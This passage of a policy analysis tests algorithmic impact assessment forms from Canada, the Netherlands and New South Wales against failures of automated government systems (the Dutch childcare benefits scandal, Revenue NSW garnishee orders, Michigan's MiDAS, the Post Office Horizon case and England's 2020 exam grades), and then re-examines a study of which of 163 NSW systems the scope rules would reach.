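| Level at the midpoint | | II | III | IV |

The Level IV result is fragile because its 128 points are the minimum for that level. If the data area belonged in the middle third, both versions of the known facts would result in Level III. The gap between the results for the authority's description and the known facts is less fragile. An official who described the model as a filter for paperwork errors, and said a colleague made the real decision, would probably have got Level II and avoided the stricter safeguards.

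### Whether selecting people for review only assists an official

Canada's directive covers software that selects people for checks because, according to the Government of Canada, it applies to any tool that helps to make an administrative decision "or related assessment about a client". But its exemption for straightforward legal criteria might have exempted part of the Dutch system. The University of Antwerp describes a separate program that checked parents' documents and stopped the allowance at the slightest mistake, such as an unsigned form. An official could have argued that looking for a signature takes no judgement. The program was also extremely accurate, so questions about accuracy would not have revealed a problem.

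The AIA would have required the tax authority to choose either "full automation" or "partial automation" for the risk model as a whole. Full automation would have been the fairer answer, because the tax authority used the model to approve low-risk claims with no official involved, and payments to parents it selected stopped before an official had reached any conclusion. But partial automation also sounds like the Dutch model, since it includes supporting an officer with assessments, recommendations or intermediate decisions.

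The University of Antwerp says that no official assessed the flagged claims, but Amnesty International, citing specific pages of the regulator's report, says that officials reviewed them by hand and could label the parent a fraudster. Amnesty's account is probably more reliable. The claim that no official assessed them may have arisen because the suspension was automatic.

A tool that only sorts work can score very low. The Government of Canada program with the 30-point assessment was a machine-learning tool for managing employment-insurance work. A Dutch official could have written a similar description of a system that cut off people's income.

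European data protection law made the same distinction between algorithms that decide and those that assist. On Amnesty's reading, people had a right to meaningful information about an algorithm's logic only when the decision was fully automated. Perversely, parents whose claims the system approved automatically therefore had this right, while those it selected for investigation did not, because an official was involved.

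At Level III, a human must make the final decision, and in the Dutch case a human already did. Better information might have helped the official question the selection, but it would not have changed the repayment. Suppose the official opens the mother's file and finds that she paid €100 too little. The official has the facts right and applies the law as the courts read it, so the mother still owes €14,400.

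Peer review would have been more useful for catching the citizenship factor. A reviewer who obtained the list of risk factors could have found it in minutes, and if the review had been published, the public would have known years earlier. But the tax authority would have had to hand over the list. The Ombudsman investigated the model separately and couldn't establish how it used nationality, and the data protection regulator said the tax authority had repeatedly misled it. As with Robodebt, a reviewer chosen by the agency would probably have done no better.

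### The Dutch assessment written after the scandal

The Dutch government published a different kind of form in March 2022, 14 months after the cabinet fell. The Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations' *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022) has no points and no risk levels. A team discusses each question and writes down its answer and reasons. The assessment has four parts:

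1. Why: the problem, the objective, the public values at stake, the legal basis, and who is responsible.
2. What: the data that go into the algorithm, then the algorithm itself, including its accuracy and whether people can understand it.
3. How: what officials do with the output, and how the organisation evaluates and supervises its use.
4. Fundamental rights: which rights the algorithm infringes, which laws apply, how serious the interference is, and whether it is justified.

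Red text marks places where the team's answer may point to a serious risk. The team finishes only when it has answered every question satisfactorily and the rights assessment in Part 4 comes out positive. Otherwise it must consider safeguards or alternatives and repeat the process. This is still a self-assessment, because the organisation that commissions the algorithm is responsible for carrying out the assessment.

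In Part 1, the tax authority would have had to state which problem it was solving and why that required an algorithm. The political pressure came from newspaper reports around 2011 and 2012 about organised benefit fraud involving Bulgarian families. The University of Antwerp estimated that this fraud cost about €10 million. The team would then have had to rank its objectives and quantify them where possible. An honest team would have listed recovering enough money to pay for the fraud detection. With that target written next to the question of which public values might suffer, someone could have asked what would happen to parents if there wasn't enough fraud to meet it.

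But the guidance accepts cost-cutting as an objective and doesn't treat a financial target as a warning sign. One of its examples is an algorithm that lets an organisation cut four full-time jobs. A team could have entered the recovery target and continued with the form.

The AIA also has questions about the reasons for automating, alternatives without automation, trade-offs between clients' interests and the program's aims, and the human rights frameworks the department considered. Officials answer many of these in text boxes, which probably don't affect the score. The larger difference from the Dutch form is that no set of answers on the AIA rules out using a system. Even Level IV only adds safeguards and requires Treasury Board approval. A team using the Dutch form cannot complete the assessment without justifying the interference with people's rights.

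Whether the team considers the repayment rule when it completes Part 4 depends on how far it follows the algorithm's consequences. The Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations asks the team to weigh whether using the algorithm is desirable, given the rights and values it affects. If the team sees the interference as an extra check on someone's paperwork, it could reasonably call that proportionate. If it takes into account what officials do with a high score, which it described in Part 3, it will find a €14,400 debt for a €100 mistake.

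A team that got this far could have refused to use the model, removed the citizenship factor or insisted that payments continue during a check, but it couldn't have rewritten Article 26. If it had abandoned the model, officials would have gone back to choosing families by hand under the same rule, and their treatment of the Ghanaian parents doesn't suggest that they would have chosen fairly.

The team includes a legal adviser for all four parts, and before 2018, when the scandal became public, that adviser could have cited the highest administrative court in defence of the rule. The ministry lists interest groups and citizen panels for only one part, and the questions about objectives and values describe them as possible participants. Parents might therefore have helped to define the problem but been absent when the team weighed their rights. The ministry says its list is not exhaustive,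 so a conscientious team could have invited them anyway.

The Dutch form's designers knew how the scandal had ended, so the form is likely to fit this case well. A good fit is therefore weak evidence of how well the form would work on a failure nobody has seen before.

### Amnesty's case for a mandatory assessment, and the case against

The tax authority never assessed the model's effect on human rights. Amnesty International argues that doing so before and during the model's use would have allowed the authority to identify and reduce the harm. Amnesty wants governments to make such assessments mandatory and binding, from design through to evaluation, and to involve independent experts, oversight bodies and the communities affected. It does not think the data protection assessment required by European law is a substitute, because that assessment covers the handling of personal data but not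 the social and economic circumstances in which officials use a system.

The argument is strongest for the citizenship factor, because any assessor could have seen it in the model. But the assessor would also have had to consider it wrong. In 2020 the Dutch justice ministry held that risk profiles could include nationality as long as it wasn't the only factor. In January 2021, during a parliamentary debate on the scandal, Prime Minister Mark Rutte refused to end the practice. A tax official in 2013 is unlikely to have been stricter, and would more likely have recorded the factor and called it justified.

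Amnesty's answer is to combine the assessment with a legal ban on using nationality to score people for fraud and an oversight body whose decisions are binding. Those measures would probably have worked, mainly because the ban would have ruled out using nationality before anyone filled in a form. An assessment alone is less likely to work. Amsterdam completed a human rights assessment for Smart Check and left nationality out of the model, but the biases that mattered showed up only in testing.

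The opposing view is that the failure lay mainly with the institutions that are supposed to control the government. Bouwmeester argues that weaknesses in parliament's control during lawmaking, and in later scrutiny by parliament and the courts, helped the scandal begin and last. Similar scandals elsewhere support this. Norway's welfare agency wrongly demanded repayment from at least 2,400 people, and courts wrongly convicted 80 of fraud, because national law conflicted with European rules. In Ireland, the state unlawfully charged elderly people in care for nearly three decades. Bouwmeester's account of these two cases doesn't mention an algorithm, so an assessment triggered by the use of an algorithm would presumably never have started.

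This view seems right about the repayment rule. Parliament passed the law, officials applied it, and the highest administrative court upheld it. This view explains the discrimination less well, because the courts' reading of Article 26 gave the tax authority no reason to count citizenship against anyone.

Judges also had little chance to examine the model, because parents didn't know an algorithm had selected them and so couldn't argue in court that it had discriminated against them. If the tax authority had published an accurate form in 2013, the parents' lawyers could have used the citizenship factor as evidence. This is probably the best argument for an assessment in the Dutch case, and it depends more on publication than on the risk level or the balancing of rights.

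The repayment rule needed a different kind of assessment. The Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations refers its teams to a separate Dutch framework for policy and legislation, which covers the choice of policy tools and whether the rules are legitimate. The question of whether a family should lose its whole allowance over a missing signature fits naturally in that kind of assessment. Parliament could have asked it in 2005, eight years before the tax authority had a risk model.

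## Four more failures put through the forms

The Dutch tax authority applied a harsh law as the courts interpreted it. Revenue NSW, the tax and debt agency of New South Wales, had the legal power to take money from people's bank accounts, but it used software to do so in a way the law didn't allow. Three other cases failed in different ways. Michigan used its MiDAS program to accuse tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud, the UK Post Office used faulty accounts from its Horizon software to prosecute its own branch managers, and England's exam regulator used a statistical model to grade pupils who hadn't sat an exam.

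### Revenue NSW's orders to banks

A garnishee order requires someone who owes money to a debtor, such as the bank holding the debtor's savings, to pay the creditor instead. Revenue NSW has been able to issue these orders for unpaid fines since 1998, without going to court or warning the debtor first. It began sending them to banks electronically in about 2013. The number of orders rose from 6,905 in the 2010–11 financial year to 1,517,748 in 2017–18, about 220 times as many.

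From January 2016, software also decided who would get an order, according to the NSW Ombudsman's *Revenue NSW* (2024). One program held the records of people with unpaid fines. Another checked each person against fixed criteria, such as whether enough time had passed and whether the person was known to be dead, and queued those who qualified. Each night, without needing an official's approval, it sent the banks a file that typically contained thousands of names.

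The Fines Act allows an order only if the commissioner or a delegate is "satisfied" that the law authorises enforcement. The lawyers who advised the Ombudsman and the agency agreed that this requires a person to think about the decision. The Ombudsman therefore found that Revenue NSW had broken the law from January 2016 to March 2019. This failure is unusual because the orders would have been unlawful even if the software had been right about every debt.

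The hardship people complained about had a different cause. An order could empty an account, and some people found out at the supermarket checkout. Complaints to the Ombudsman peaked at 220 in 2014–15, before the agency automated the decision. By 2017–18, when the agency issued 1.5 million orders, complaints had fallen to 96, probably because it had told banks in August 2016 to leave a minimum balance. Complaints led officials to the fault in the ArriveCAN case, but here they fell by more than half while the legal fault remained.

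The Canadian form would probably cover the system, because the system replaced an official's decision about someone's money. But Revenue NSW would have been tempted to claim the exemption for straightforward legal criteria. It later told the Ombudsman that the decision was "of a particularly limited and straightforward nature" and required an official only to be satisfied of some basic facts.

As in the Dutch case, the agency could truthfully have answered on the AIA that it needed no new legal authority. Here the problem was who had to exercise the power.

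The risk level matters more than usual in this case because Level III requires a human decision and Level II does not. With the rough midpoints from the Robodebt estimate and data in the middle third, the system would score about 82 points (Level II) if its impact was also in the middle third, and about 100 (Level III) if its impact was in the highest third. At Level II, Revenue NSW could have met every requirement specific to that level and still broken the Fines Act with every order.

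Canada's duty to consult lawyers before development would have had a better chance of catching the problem. A lawyer who read the relevant section would probably have noticed the word "satisfied", and Australian federal guidance had warned since 2007 against fully automating discretionary decisions. But when the Ombudsman formally suggested in December 2018 that Revenue NSW get external legal advice, the agency said eleven months later that it had obtained none and didn't need any. It first received written advice from the state's Crown Solicitor in February 2022, after the Ombudsman had published a barrister's opinion that the system was unlawful.

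A requirement would have been harder to decline than a suggestion. The agency also had little reason to fear a lawsuit, because a person who overturned an order would still owe the fine.

### What happened when an official had to approve the orders

In March 2019 Revenue NSW added a human decision, much as Level III would have required. Each day an official received a report on the whole batch, with a traffic light for each rule. A green light might mean that everyone on the list was over 18 and under 70. If all the lights were green, the official approved the file and the banks received it.

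The software had already applied the same rules when it chose the names, so the lights were almost always green. A red light would mainly have meant a coding error or a mismatch between the two sets of checks. The official could learn from the report that the software had followed its rules, but very little about the people on the list.

The Ombudsman called the arrangement in place until March 2022 "wrong", but did not call it unlawful, because some officials might have been thinking properly about what they approved. The agency then added explanations of the lights and a box for the official to tick. The state's Solicitor General advised that the revised process complied with the Fines Act and saw no necessary limit on how many orders one official could approve at once. The Solicitor General also warned that a court might find it artificial to suppose that anyone can think about thousands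 of people simultaneously. The Ombudsman's own barristers still considered the process unlawful, but the Ombudsman accepted the Solicitor General's view.

At the 2017–18 volume, spending one minute on each order would have taken about 25,000 hours a year, the work of roughly 15 full-time officials. The agency could probably have staffed that, but an official can't learn much about a person in a minute. A requirement for human approval evidently needs to specify what the human must look at.

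### The assessments Revenue NSW did complete

The program that chose the names in 2016 may have fallen outside the New South Wales form's scope because it used fixed rules. In September 2018, Revenue NSW added a machine-learned model to identify vulnerable people and take them out of the queue. It trained the model on the records of 60,000 people whom staff had judged eligible for a refund. An AI-only assessment could therefore have examined this model but ignored the rules that determined whose money to take. Adding the model may have brought the whole system within scope, but by then the system had been running for more than two and a half years.

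The Audit Office of NSW's *Revenue NSW's administration of hardship assistance*, published in October 2025, shows that the agency assessed its tools against the state's ethical principles for AI in April 2021, five months after it received the barrister's opinion. The agency revised the approval report in May, but the Ombudsman's account attributes that change to the opinion and doesn't mention the ethics assessment.

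Revenue NSW had not reassessed the tools under the framework that became the AIAF, and no rule required it to. It prepared a detailed risk assessment of the automated orders in 2023, after the Ombudsman's reviews, but the auditors found no evidence that anyone had updated it since. Some of the agency's assessments lacked complete risk ratings or details of safeguards.

The vulnerability model's measured accuracy fell from 97% in July 2021 to 83% in April 2025. The agency had never set a target, so it had no basis for deciding whether 83% was good enough. The auditor told the agency to have a current risk assessment for every automation and AI tool by October 2026, according to iTnews' *Revenue NSW directed to document its AI risk*.

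Other agencies have the same gap. IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run* reports that a later audit found two of 15 AI projects had not been assessed because they were older than the framework.

### How MiDAS turned silence into fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, on 1 October 2013. MiDAS compared people's benefit claims with the wages their employers reported each quarter. If an employer didn't report weekly earnings, the program spread the quarter's pay evenly over 13 weeks, the same assumption that produced false debts under Robodebt.

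A mismatch triggered a questionnaire, which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* describes in detail. The questionnaire asked whether the person had intentionally given false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits, with eight possible answers to the second question. Anyone who chose "I needed the money", or who said that another person had filed or certified the claim, received a finding of intentional fraud, even if they had denied any intent to deceive.

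People who didn't reply within 10 days online, or 14 days by post, received the same finding. Many had little chance of replying. The program reviewed claims from the previous six years, so it contacted people who had long since stopped receiving benefits. Its emails told them to check their online account but didn't mention fraud, and it kept sending letters to addresses even after earlier letters had come back.

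The penalty was four times the overpayment if the overpayment was US$500 or more. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the people who sued, was told to repay US$7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of US$28,380. An examiner had opened her case by hand, but the fraud finding was based on her failure to answer the questionnaire. If people didn't appeal or pay, the program intercepted their tax refunds, and the agency could then take money from their wages.

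### What the error rate measured

The best-known figure for MiDAS is an error rate of 93%, which the Associated Press (2017) reported from a partial state review. Reviewers found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to the Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The final review covered 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and hadn't appealed, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator.

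In most reversed cases, the agency said, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud, so these figures don't mean that 85% of people owed nothing. The reviewers also overturned every finding based only on a failure to reply, so the rate partly reflects a general decision about how to treat non-replies. The result is still damning, because Michigan law required intent for a fraud finding and the program could not judge intent.

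The 44% figure gives a rough idea of how often human decisions are wrong. If the two groups of cases were comparable, sending all 40,195 computer-decided cases to an investigator would have prevented about 16,500 wrong findings and left about 17,700. But the groups probably weren't comparable, since the program selected which cases to refer and may have referred the harder ones. Investigators may also have followed the same "logic trees" as the software, in which case adding them would have prevented fewer wrong findings.

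It is also unclear how much of MiDAS was automatic. Computers decided 64% of the cases in the final review, but the agency elsewhere estimated that only about 14.8% of fraud determinations may have resulted from automatic adjudication. The difference may depend on what counts as automatic, because staff could complete some stages of a case by recording that no reply had arrived. An agency would face the same ambiguity when filling in a form that asked it to choose between full and partial automation.

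### MiDAS on the Canadian form

Canada's rules would clearly have covered MiDAS. Like Robodebt, it would probably have scored Level II on the agency's own account and Level III on the known facts. The agency could have cited the right to appeal within 30 days as evidence that mistakes were reversible, although many people learned of the fraud finding only after the deadline.

The AIA's questions about the reasons for automating fit this case closely. CSG, one of the agency's contractors, had recommended automation to "reverse the Agency culture where staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud". A peer reviewer would have learned from an honest answer that the agency was replacing staff partly because those staff considered the penalty too harsh. But the official purpose was to improve "timeliness and quality", and the agency would presumably have written that instead. The answer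 condition therefore fails first, which also lowers the level.

At Level III, the agency could not have let the program decide alone. Michigan eventually adopted a similar safeguard without a form. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the state switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, four months after a group of claimants sued, and trained staff have reviewed all potential fraud cases since. In November 2015, the US Department of Labor found that the state had violated federal law, partly because staff had not assessed people's credibility before the state decided they had lied.

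The courts gave a less complete verdict. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports a US$20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, while the final review had covered almost 50,000. The settlement covered fewer people partly because the class could include only those from whom the state first collected money on or after 9 March 2015, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022). In a separate federal case, the appeals court ruled in favour of two agency supervisors because the four remaining plaintiffs hadn't shown that the procedures they faced violated clearly established law (Sutton, 2023).

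### Horizon and the limits of scope

The UK Post Office began installing Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Horizon recorded sales and calculated how much cash each branch should hold, but it made no official decisions about anyone. The subpostmasters who ran the branches were often liable for any shortfall, and faults in the software could make the accounts show shortfalls that didn't exist. The Post Office used the figures to demand money from subpostmasters and to prosecute them for theft, fraud and false accounting.

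The first volume of the public inquiry's report, published in July 2025, put the number of people prosecuted at roughly 1,000. One of those convicted, Jo Hamilton, has said that a shortfall of about £2,000 doubled while she followed the Post Office helpline's instructions. In December 2019, the High Court ruled in a case brought by 555 claimants that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust".

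*Are We Regulating the Right Digital Systems* (Bello y Villarino, Weatherall and colleagues, 2025) mentions Horizon, Robodebt and the Revenue NSW orders as evidence that simple systems can do serious harm. That is correct, but extending an AI-only form to all automated decision systems would bring in the Revenue NSW orders and probably not Horizon, because Horizon's software kept accounts and people decided whom to prosecute.

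It seems reasonable for the forms to leave Horizon out. One could argue that Canada's directive should cover it, because the directive also applies to tools that only support a decision about a client, and false shortfalls supported the Post Office's decisions. But subpostmasters were contractors who ran branches, not clients who applied for a service. If the directive were read broadly enough to include Horizon, a department might also have to assess its payroll, expenses and stock-control software, which would create many false alarms, since any of these systems can produce a figure that someone later uses to accuse an employee.

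A completed form would probably not have helped anyway. For years the Post Office maintained that Horizon was reliable and that Fujitsu couldn't alter branch accounts remotely. Both claims were false. In 2010, staff from the two organisations discussed a fault that had affected the accounts of about 60 branches. Their notes listed possible damage to ongoing legal cases among the risks if the fault became widely known. An organisation in that position would have been very unlikely to disclose the fault on a form.

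A rule about evidence would have addressed the failure more directly. For most of the period, courts in England presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. Subpostmasters had to find that evidence, while Fujitsu held the log of known errors. If prosecutors had been obliged to disclose the log and show that no known fault could explain the shortfall, defence lawyers could have examined the log and the prosecution's reasoning. That check would also have come when prosecutors were using the figures to seek a conviction that could lead to prison, rather than when the Post Office bought the software.

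### The 2020 exam grades

In March 2020 the British government cancelled the summer exams in England because of the pandemic. The education secretary directed Ofqual, the exam regulator, to keep grades as close as possible to the pattern of previous years. For A-levels, the exams that largely determine university places, schools sent in the grade they thought each pupil would have achieved and a ranking of the pupils in each subject.

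For larger classes, Ofqual's model did not use the teachers' grades. It took the school's results in the subject over the previous three years, adjusted them for how this year's pupils had done in earlier exams, and assigned the resulting grades to pupils in rank order.

Suppose a school entered 20 pupils for chemistry. In earlier years, 5% of its chemistry pupils had failed and none had received the top grade, A*. If this year's group was similar, the model would predict one fail and no A*. The pupil ranked last could fail even if the teacher had predicted a C, and no pupil would get more than an A, even if they were the best chemist the school had ever had.

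The model used teachers' grades alone for very small classes and gave them some weight in classes of up to about 15. Teachers' grades were generous on average, so this favoured subjects and schools with small classes, including many private schools.

Ofqual published the results on 13 August. About 39% of A-level grades were lower than the teachers' predictions, about 3.5% by two grades or more. A lower grade wasn't necessarily wrong, because the teachers' predictions would have given about 38% of entries an A or A*, compared with about 25% the year before. But without an exam, a pupil had no way to show that they were the exception. After four days of protests, the government let pupils have the teacher's grade wherever it was higher.

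### What the equality assessment asked

Ofqual had consulted the public in April and published an equality impact assessment with the proposals. The assessment focused on legally protected groups, such as disabled pupils and ethnic minorities, and on whether teachers might grade or rank them unfairly. Ofqual decided not to adjust the rankings for possible bias or to take account of whether a school's results had been improving.

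Respondents to the consultation raised the concern that able pupils at schools with weak past results could lose out, which later caused the protests. In July, a parliamentary committee also raised concerns about improving schools and the narrow grounds for appeal. When Ofqual published the results, it reported that its analysis had found no sign of systematic disadvantage to particular groups. This could be true even if thousands of pupils received the wrong grade, because errors in both directions can cancel out in a group's average.

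The AIA would have added questions about how the decision affected individuals, whether they could challenge it and whether the effect was reversible. Ofqual could have answered these fairly accurately, because it had published its reasoning and knew that appeals would be limited. The case meets the question condition only partly, because the equality questions concern groups. It clearly fails the consequence condition, because there were no exam scripts to mark, the education secretary wanted a familiar distribution of grades, and universities needed results in August.

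At best, a form could have forced a smaller change. At Level III, for example, someone might have had to review every grade at least two below the teacher's. That would have been about 25,000 of the roughly 720,000 A-level entries, which seems feasible over a summer if exam boards had planned for it in April. The review would have caught the most extreme results, but most of the pupils who protested would still have had a lower grade than their teacher predicted.

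### How each case fares

The table uses the Canadian form and adds the New South Wales form where its narrower scope changes the result. The confidence ratings are judgements about how well the evidence supports each entry.

| Condition | Revenue NSW | MiDAS | Horizon | 2020 exam grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In scope | Canada: probably (medium confidence). NSW: doubtful before September 2018 (medium) | Canada: yes (high). NSW: doubtful, as it used fixed rules (medium) | No (medium) | Canada: yes (high). NSW: depends on whether the model counts as AI (low) |
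| Likely level | II or III, depending on the impact score (low) | II on the agency's account, III on the facts (medium) | None, as no form would be required (medium) | III (low) |
| Question that fits | Only partly; it asks whether a power exists, not who must use it (medium) | Yes, on the reasons for automating (medium) | Partly, on data errors (low) | Partly, with more on groups than on individual accuracy (medium) |
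| Likely answer | "No new authority needed", given sincerely (high) | A favourable account of the purpose and of appeals (medium) | That the software was reliable (high) | Mostly accurate (medium) |
| Forced consequence | Human approval at Level III, probably in bulk (medium) | Human decisions at Level III, which might prevent up to half the wrong findings (low) | None (high) | Perhaps a review of extreme cases, but not a different model (medium) |

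On the Canadian form, the first condition that clearly fails is the question for Revenue NSW, the answer for MiDAS, scope for Horizon and consequence for the exam grades. Four cases picked because they failed in different ways will break the forms in different places, so this result doesn't show that real failures are spread evenly across the conditions. Replacing Horizon with another benefits system would probably put all four cases within Canada's scope, while replacing the exam model with another accounting system would put two of them outside it.

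Some of the evidence depends less on the choice of cases. The Revenue NSW orders show the same system before and after the agency added human approval, and the MiDAS review compares findings made with and without an investigator. Both comparisons suggest that the human decision required at Level III is a much weaker safeguard than it sounds, though the Michigan comparison is limited because the program selected which cases to refer. The weakness of the question about legal authority also depends less on the cases, because it comes from the question's wording and would affect any agency that has a power but uses it wrongly.

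The cases also leave out failures that nobody has discovered. Hardly anyone had a reason to sue over the Revenue NSW fault, and it came to light because one Ombudsman's office kept asking about the law after complaints had fallen. An agency elsewhere could have the same fault without appearing on any list of scandals. Measuring how often the scope rules leave out a risky system would require a list of systems that weren't chosen because they had failed.

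## Which of 163 government systems the scope rules would reach

Bello y Villarino and colleagues checked which of 163 automated decision systems that New South Wales agencies were using or building in early 2024 looked risky, and which used AI. Most of the systems that looked risky didn't use AI, so the state's AI-only assessment would probably have missed them.

### Where the list came from

*Automated Decision-Making in NSW* (Weatherall, Henman and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a survey of the state's automated systems, commissioned by the NSW Ombudsman. The researchers asked every state department, agency and local council to list each system involved in administrative decisions affecting the public, whether it was planned, being built, being piloted, in use or recently dropped. The survey covered traditional programs as well as machine learning. The Ombudsman's office checked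 and extended the answers in January and February 2024.

This produced 266 named systems, each with a short description. Bello y Villarino and colleagues removed the councils' systems and any that agencies had only planned or had already dropped, leaving 163.

The list still depends on what agencies reported, so it would omit any old program an office had forgotten. It also has no police systems, because the police are outside the Ombudsman's mandate. That is a serious gap, since police decisions can deprive people of their liberty. The study cites the Suspect Targeting Management Plan, which the NSW police used on children and young people, as a case of proven harm.

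### How one researcher rated each system

One researcher read the descriptions and answered three questions about each system. Did it show any of the six indicators of elevated risk in the 2024 AIAF? Would its use count as high risk under the European Union's AI Act? Was it AI, as the Act defines it? The researcher answered one question for every system before starting the next, waited weeks between questions, and did not look at the earlier answers. The team then sorted the answers into "yes", "no" and "could not tell".

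The AI Act, which the EU passed in 2024, applies to companies as well as public bodies. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that:

- operates with some degree of autonomy
- may adapt after deployment
- has explicit or implicit objectives
- infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions
- can influence its physical or virtual surroundings through those outputs.

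Much of this fits almost any software, so the classification depends mostly on whether a system "infers". The European Commission's guidelines, which aren't binding, count machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" as inference, but exclude basic data processing and ordinary rule-based programs.

A one-line description doesn't always show which side of that line a program falls on. The state's pathology service uses a program called Rippledown to look for anomalies in clinical orders and billing "based on a set of sequential rules". The researcher classified it as not AI, but the description would also fit a program that reasons from stored expert knowledge, which could count as AI.

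The Act's high-risk category depends on what a system is for. It covers the safety parts of regulated products such as lifts and medical devices, and uses in eight areas:

- biometric identification
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes.

A system in one of these areas is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human's assessment. Systems that profile people don't qualify for this exemption. The high-risk rules would not have applied to Robodebt because, although welfare benefits are on the list, dividing a year's income into fortnights isn't AI.

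The researchers used the EU definition of AI for New South Wales too, because the state's own was too loose to apply from short descriptions. The state defined AI as the ability of a computer to perform tasks that would normally require human intelligence. Using the EU definition may overstate how many systems fall outside the NSW form. The NSW Government's *NSW AI Assessment Framework* (2024) gave "automating a decision tree for fines administration" as an example of a tool that uses AI. In the framework's glossary, which the state's Agency for Clinical Innovation reproduces, AI "includes automation", but an AI system is one that infers, much as in the EU definition. An official could have cited these texts to justify either assessing a rule-based program or skipping the assessment. Bello y Villarino and colleagues point out that officials have a reason to skip it, because calling a system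 AI creates work and invites outside scrutiny.

### Most of the risky systems were not AI

The researcher could answer both the NSW risk question and the AI question for 113 systems.

| Potentially elevated risk in NSW? | Not AI | AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 34 | 30 | 64 |
| Yes | 29 | 20 | 49 |
| Total | 63 | 50 | 113 |

Of the 49 systems with potentially elevated risk, 29 (59%) were not AI.

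The table also shows that whether a system uses AI is a poor indicator of its risk. Risk was elevated in 46% of the systems that weren't AI (29 of 63) and 40% of those that were (20 of 50), a difference small enough to be chance. Picking 50 of the 113 systems at random would yield about 22 with elevated risk on average, slightly more than the 20 found among the AI systems.

More than 20 systems on the list had descriptions such as "rule-based" or "automated decision trees". Among those that the researcher rated as risky but not AI were:

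- a partly automated decision tree for classifying prison inmates
- a tool for admitting defendants to the state's Drug Court program and managing them
- a case management system for victims of crime
- a system that registers a birth automatically if the parents' form passes every rule
- a program that processes food businesses' licences in bulk, with a mobile version that determines the outcome of inspections.

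Nothing suggests that agencies built or run these systems badly. Humans make the final decision in the great majority of systems in the original survey, although the Revenue NSW orders show that this can be little safeguard. Large projects may also go through the state's general assurance process for digital projects, which mainly covers budgets, complexity and the risk of failure.

The share of risky systems that weren't AI, 59% without the other 50 systems, would fall to 29% if all 50 were AI with elevated risk and rise to 80% if all were risky but not AI. So if the ratings are right, an AI-only rule misses at least 29% of the risky systems.

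### How reliable the risk ratings are

A second researcher rated a random sample of 34 systems for NSW risk and gave the same answer as the first for 18 of them (53%). Random answers would match about a third of the time.

| First researcher | Second researcher | Systems | What they were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Could not tell | 9 | The first researcher probably knew some of them already |
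| Could not tell | No | 2 | An ordering system and a security tool |
| No | Yes | 3 | Chatbots |
| Could not tell | Yes | 1 | An online wills service |
| Yes | No | 1 | A rebate for motorists who pay road tolls |

Bello y Villarino and colleagues consider this reasonably consistent, since 11 of the 16 mismatches arose because the researchers lacked information that an agency would have. That is partly fair, but both researchers gave definite answers for at most 22 systems, and they contradicted each other on four of those. Agencies filling in the form would presumably disagree about as often.

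The chatbots planned visitors' trips or answered questions about leave or a website's content. The second researcher thought they were autonomous enough to count as elevated risk, but the first thought their tasks were too narrow. On the wills service, the researchers disagreed about whether software that selects the documents a senior official must examine "directly influences" the official's decision. This resembles the Dutch argument over whether selecting parents for a check was part of the decision.

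The chatbots affect the main result most because they probably count as AI. Three in a sample of 34 would be about 14 in the full list. If the second researcher was right about all of them, 63 systems would have elevated risk, and the AI-only rule would still miss the 29 (46%) that are not AI. Two of the researchers published all the ratings in *Analysis of Risk levels and use of AI in Automated Decision-Making systems* (2025), so anyone who disagrees with particular ratings can redo the count.

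The study also compared the two risk tests, leaving aside whether a system was AI. It had definite answers on both for 104 systems.

| High risk in the EU? | Not elevated risk in NSW | Elevated risk in NSW | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 51 | 18 | 69 |
| Yes | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| Total | 61 | 43 | 104 |

The tests agreed on 76 systems, or 73%. Some of that agreement is due to chance, because two tests that each clear most systems will often clear the same ones. Given how often each test flagged a system, chance alone would produce about 55 matches. The actual number is 21 higher, out of a possible 49. This gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.43, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The study doesn't report kappa, but it can be calculated from the table. A value of 0.43 indicates moderate agreement, and the true figure may be lower because the same person applied both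 tests.

The EU test alone flagged ten systems, which is odd because a system needs to meet only one of the six New South Wales (NSW) indicators, and one of those is whether a failure or misuse could harm anyone. Almost any system in policing, welfare or the courts would probably meet that one. The researcher seems to have read the NSW indicators more narrowly than their wording requires, which would also explain the disagreement over the chatbots.

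### What a 43% flag rate says about the scandals

The 2024 indicators flagged 49 of the 113 ordinary systems on the list, or 43%. They would also have flagged Robodebt, but a form that picked systems at random at that rate would flag three out of seven scandals on average.

Suppose that 5% of systems eventually fail badly, as in the earlier example of 10 in 200, and that the indicators flag every one of them. A flagged system would then have about a 12% chance of failing badly, compared with 5% for all systems. That difference may justify a closer look, but nobody would cancel a project because of it.

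The study has no data on which systems harmed anyone, so the 43% is not a false-alarm rate. But if serious failures are rare, the false-alarm rate must be close to 43%. For example, if five of the 113 systems failed and the indicators flagged all five, they would also have flagged 44 of the 108 sound systems, or 41%.

Officials following the 2024 instructions might have flagged more systems, because under the framework they were to assume elevated risk when unsure, whereas the study set its uncertain cases aside. Only 64 of the 163 systems got a clear "no" in the comparison with AI, so a cautious official who had only the descriptions might have flagged up to 99, or 61%. The real figure would probably be lower, because agencies know more about their own systems than the short descriptions include.

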